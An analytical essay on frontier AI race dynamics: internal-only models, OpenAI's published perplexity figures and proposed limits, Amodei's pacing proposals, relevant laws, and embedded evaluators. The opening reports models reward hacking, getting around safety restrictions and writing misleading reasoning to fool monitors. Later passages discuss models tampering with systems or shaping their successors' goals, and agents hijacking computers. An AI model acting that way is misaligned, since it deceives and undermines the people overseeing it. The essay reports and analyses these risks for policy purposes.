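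According to Daily Sabah's summary, the employees had two main worries. The first was that more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat on the tests that developers partly train them by rewarding them for passing, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second was that the most advanced models increasingly leave their real reasoning out of the written reasoning that researchers have relied on to catch cheating. Some have written misleading explanations that would satisfy a human monitor.

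Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today describes a compromise in which outsiders would use the models through products for business, science and mathematics, without access to the models' full capabilities.

Keeping models internal would remove some of the ways demonstrations speed up a race. Rivals couldn't distill the models, and customers and investors would have fewer impressive new products to pay for. But developers would lose revenue, so they might feel more pressure to publish striking results to show investors that they were still ahead. Their staff could also still use the models to build better ones, so AI progress might continue at nearly the same pace while the public saw less of it.

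Secrecy on this scale is hard to maintain. The Axios report, for example, revealed that both companies had much stronger models than they were selling, and politicians reacted within a day. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year.

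One company's restraint may not persuade its competitors to follow. In August, the month OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, which weren't the same as Astra.

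A more basic objection is that a model can do harm without ever being released. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a company that uses each AI system to help build the next. If one of these systems has harmful goals and does most of the research, it can shape the goals of its successors. Checking a model just before its public release would then be too late. Anthropic's risk report considers the related danger that a model with wide access inside a company could tamper with the company's systems or alter the results of its safety research.

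According to IBTimes UK, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model isn't safe just because its developer keeps it in-house, and that the company was prepared to delay or withhold models even if that proved costly. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model while it strengthened its security. That delay also kept Anthropic's own staff from using the model sooner, which a decision not to sell a finished model would not have done.

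## Publishing internal measurements so that developers can slow down together

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well its models had learned to predict text, from GPT-3.5 to a model it had not yet released. AI developers usually keep such measurements secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that developers would use them to agree on a limit that none of them would cross until they had better ways to monitor their models.

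### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is, on average, about the actual next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, average the logarithms and remove the minus sign. Suppose a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 1.03 and the perplexity is 2.8.

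OpenAI tests its models on some of its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. This table shows the values that Pachocki discussed. The third column is a geometric average, and assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently |
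| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solve important open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects the next range to bring new capabilities but doesn't know which ones. He also says nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at the earlier values.

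The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the graph shows little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that time after pretraining, by teaching models to reason. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scored far higher than GPT-5.2. Pachocki attributes the jump in 2026 mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only in small part to AI that helps design its successors.

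Some of this pattern could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on.

### The limits that Pachocki proposed

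OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When a model reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it started solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring work probably wouldn't keep up.

He wants developers to agree on how they will evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and to look for flaws in the argument that such a model is safe before anyone uses it. He also wants them to promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

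Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. His post is therefore an invitation to negotiate, and developers could accept it in principle without slowing down.

He considered the effect on the race, writing that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that this concern is "outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures". Unlike Christiano, he didn't estimate the size of either effect. Publishing may also have helped OpenAI commercially, since the graph shows its models improving steeply and came out three days after Anthropic's shares started trading.

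### Who followed OpenAI

Microsoft published its own score the next day. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test set. The two companies also divide text into tokens the same way, so their scores are directly comparable.

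Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have expressed doubts about the measure because a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. A model can become very good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

Anthropic may have legal reasons to be cautious about publishing internal measurements. According to Mowshowitz, the company is in a quiet period until December 14 because it has just listed its shares, and must be careful about what it says in public. Section 11 of the US Securities Act also lets investors sue if the document a company filed before selling shares left out something important. If Anthropic presented perplexity as a key measure of its progress, investors could ask why the filing hadn't included it. Microsoft has been listed for decades and doesn't have this problem.

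The law probably isn't the whole explanation. On November 30, during the quiet period, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The rules evidently didn't stop the company from discussing its development plans.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, he was alarmed by the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

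Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano assumed something similar when he guessed that a day in the later stages of AI development is worth more than a day early on. But if they are right, a demonstration that speeds up progress does more harm now than one did in 2023.

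Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law is one likely obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

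The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but the US and Chinese governments rejected a slowdown. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, qualified his support by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, Outlook India reports. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, makes a similar proposal and compares AI models to drugs, which companies keep developing but can't sell until they have tested them.

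Unlike a drug in a laboratory, an unreleased AI model can help build the next one. Amodei's main worry is that developers are already using their best models this way, and Musk's suggestion, like any plan to keep models internal, does little to prevent it.

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, addresses internal use more directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his ideas for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Developers would also have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. Amodei's waiting period would delay research that a company could begin immediately under Musk's approach while keeping the model from customers.

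Amodei also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's own strategy has a drawback. The company tries to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because recruits and customers like them. He says this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Heads of frontier developers rarely say this, and he has no commercial reason to. But he doesn't say how large the effect is, or how much of it comes from what Anthropic shows the public.

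Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that when a company races to superintelligence while setting a good example, others copy both the racing and the example. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. Amodei himself says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence on safety.

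### What the law already requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to publish perplexity figures. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require large developers to publish system cards for their frontier models and a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. These duties mostly concern models that outsiders can use.

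California's law, SB 53, also partly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, which the state doesn't have to make public. But it has to publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others. Anthropic could therefore let its staff use "Model 2" heavily without publishing a system card for it.

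New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than California's usual 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation, including the computing power used for training. Regulators can request this documentation but must keep trade secrets confidential. These duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes models that a developer makes and uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further and asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's development.

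Anthropic wants a US federal law that would also require regular reports on a company's overall risk, along with reviews by independent evaluators. A report on the whole company could cover models that it never sells.

### Informing evaluators without informing rivals

A developer can show confidential evidence to an outside group, which then publishes only its conclusions. METR did this with several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and gave METR private information about the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies had approved which private information it could include. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

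In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company. They got laptops, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make everything relevant public because some of it, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

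UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced some form of embedded evaluators too.

Six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that they would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of inspectors and have decades of experience with the process.

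Confidential access also prevents the public from checking the conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. This right was much broader than the one it had announced for the embedded team three weeks earlier.

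METR could at least say what kinds of evidence it had to leave out and whether its findings depended on them. It had a similar role in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the danger that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. But both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence in the 2026 assessment. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they could have seen it.

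Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, suspects that the redacted evidence includes Anthropic's perplexity figures, though he has no inside information. He argues that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive, because OpenAI published its own. That doesn't follow, since Pachocki said publishing had a downside that OpenAI had decided to accept.

### Whether a shared limit could work

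Unlike a limit on computing power alone, a limit on perplexity would not weaken each year as training becomes more efficient. OpenAI's graph also includes an unreleased model, and in one of Fudenberg and Koh's formal models, firms can sustain pacing only if they see each other's unreleased work soon enough. To meet that condition, OpenAI and its rivals would all have to keep publishing such measurements.

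The same figures can give rivals a target. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and already had technical information about its models. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told staff on October 15 that Microsoft had built a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing power. He used this kind of comparison to show that Microsoft was winning, a month before anyone proposed using perplexity to slow down.

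Google and Anthropic can't make the same comparison without OpenAI's code to test on. But they can see from the graph that OpenAI's pretraining started improving rapidly again in 2026, and from Pachocki's post that striking mathematical results followed. That could help a developer decide how to divide its chips between pretraining and later training.

A common limit requires comparable scores, but companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. One divides it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. The other divides it into 200 longer tokens and scores 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. The second model predicts the text better even though its published score looks worse. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which converts the total to bits and divides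 it by the number of bytes in the text. The first model then scores 0.289 and the second 0.274, which ranks them correctly.

Developers would still need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on. They would also have to agree on what to include in it, because a model unusually good at predicting code may be worse at predicting other text.

Developers would learn from comparable scores exactly how close their rivals are. In the formal models, this can make a race more dangerous when the competitors are nearly level. An embedded evaluator could reduce this risk by testing every company's base model on the same secret texts and announcing only whether each one had reached the limit. Rivals would learn much less from this than they can from OpenAI's graph. No company has agreed to this, but METR's joint report shows that several companies are willing to let one evaluator test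 their internal models.

A limit on perplexity alone would also miss much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity but makes it drastically more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay close to GPT-4's score, OpenAI probably couldn't have built GPT-4.5, which relied on a larger base model, but it could still have built most of its reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Developers who reached a limit could move their chips to reinforcement learning and continue to race. Pachocki wants the limit to use other measurements too, but he hasn't specified them.

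Finally, a limit binds only the companies that accept it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House in September on internal controls and outside audits, and Sam Altman thinks that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and neither Microsoft nor any Chinese company signed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a limit.

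Suppose the leading developers stop at a limit for six months, while a rival three months behind doesn't join and keeps progressing at its usual speed. The rival would reach the limit halfway through the pause and have three months to take the lead. Its progress might be slower in practice, because it would have no newer models to distill and might not have enough chips. The export controls that Amodei supports would give American developers more time to pause, but they also make China less likely to accept a limit of its own.
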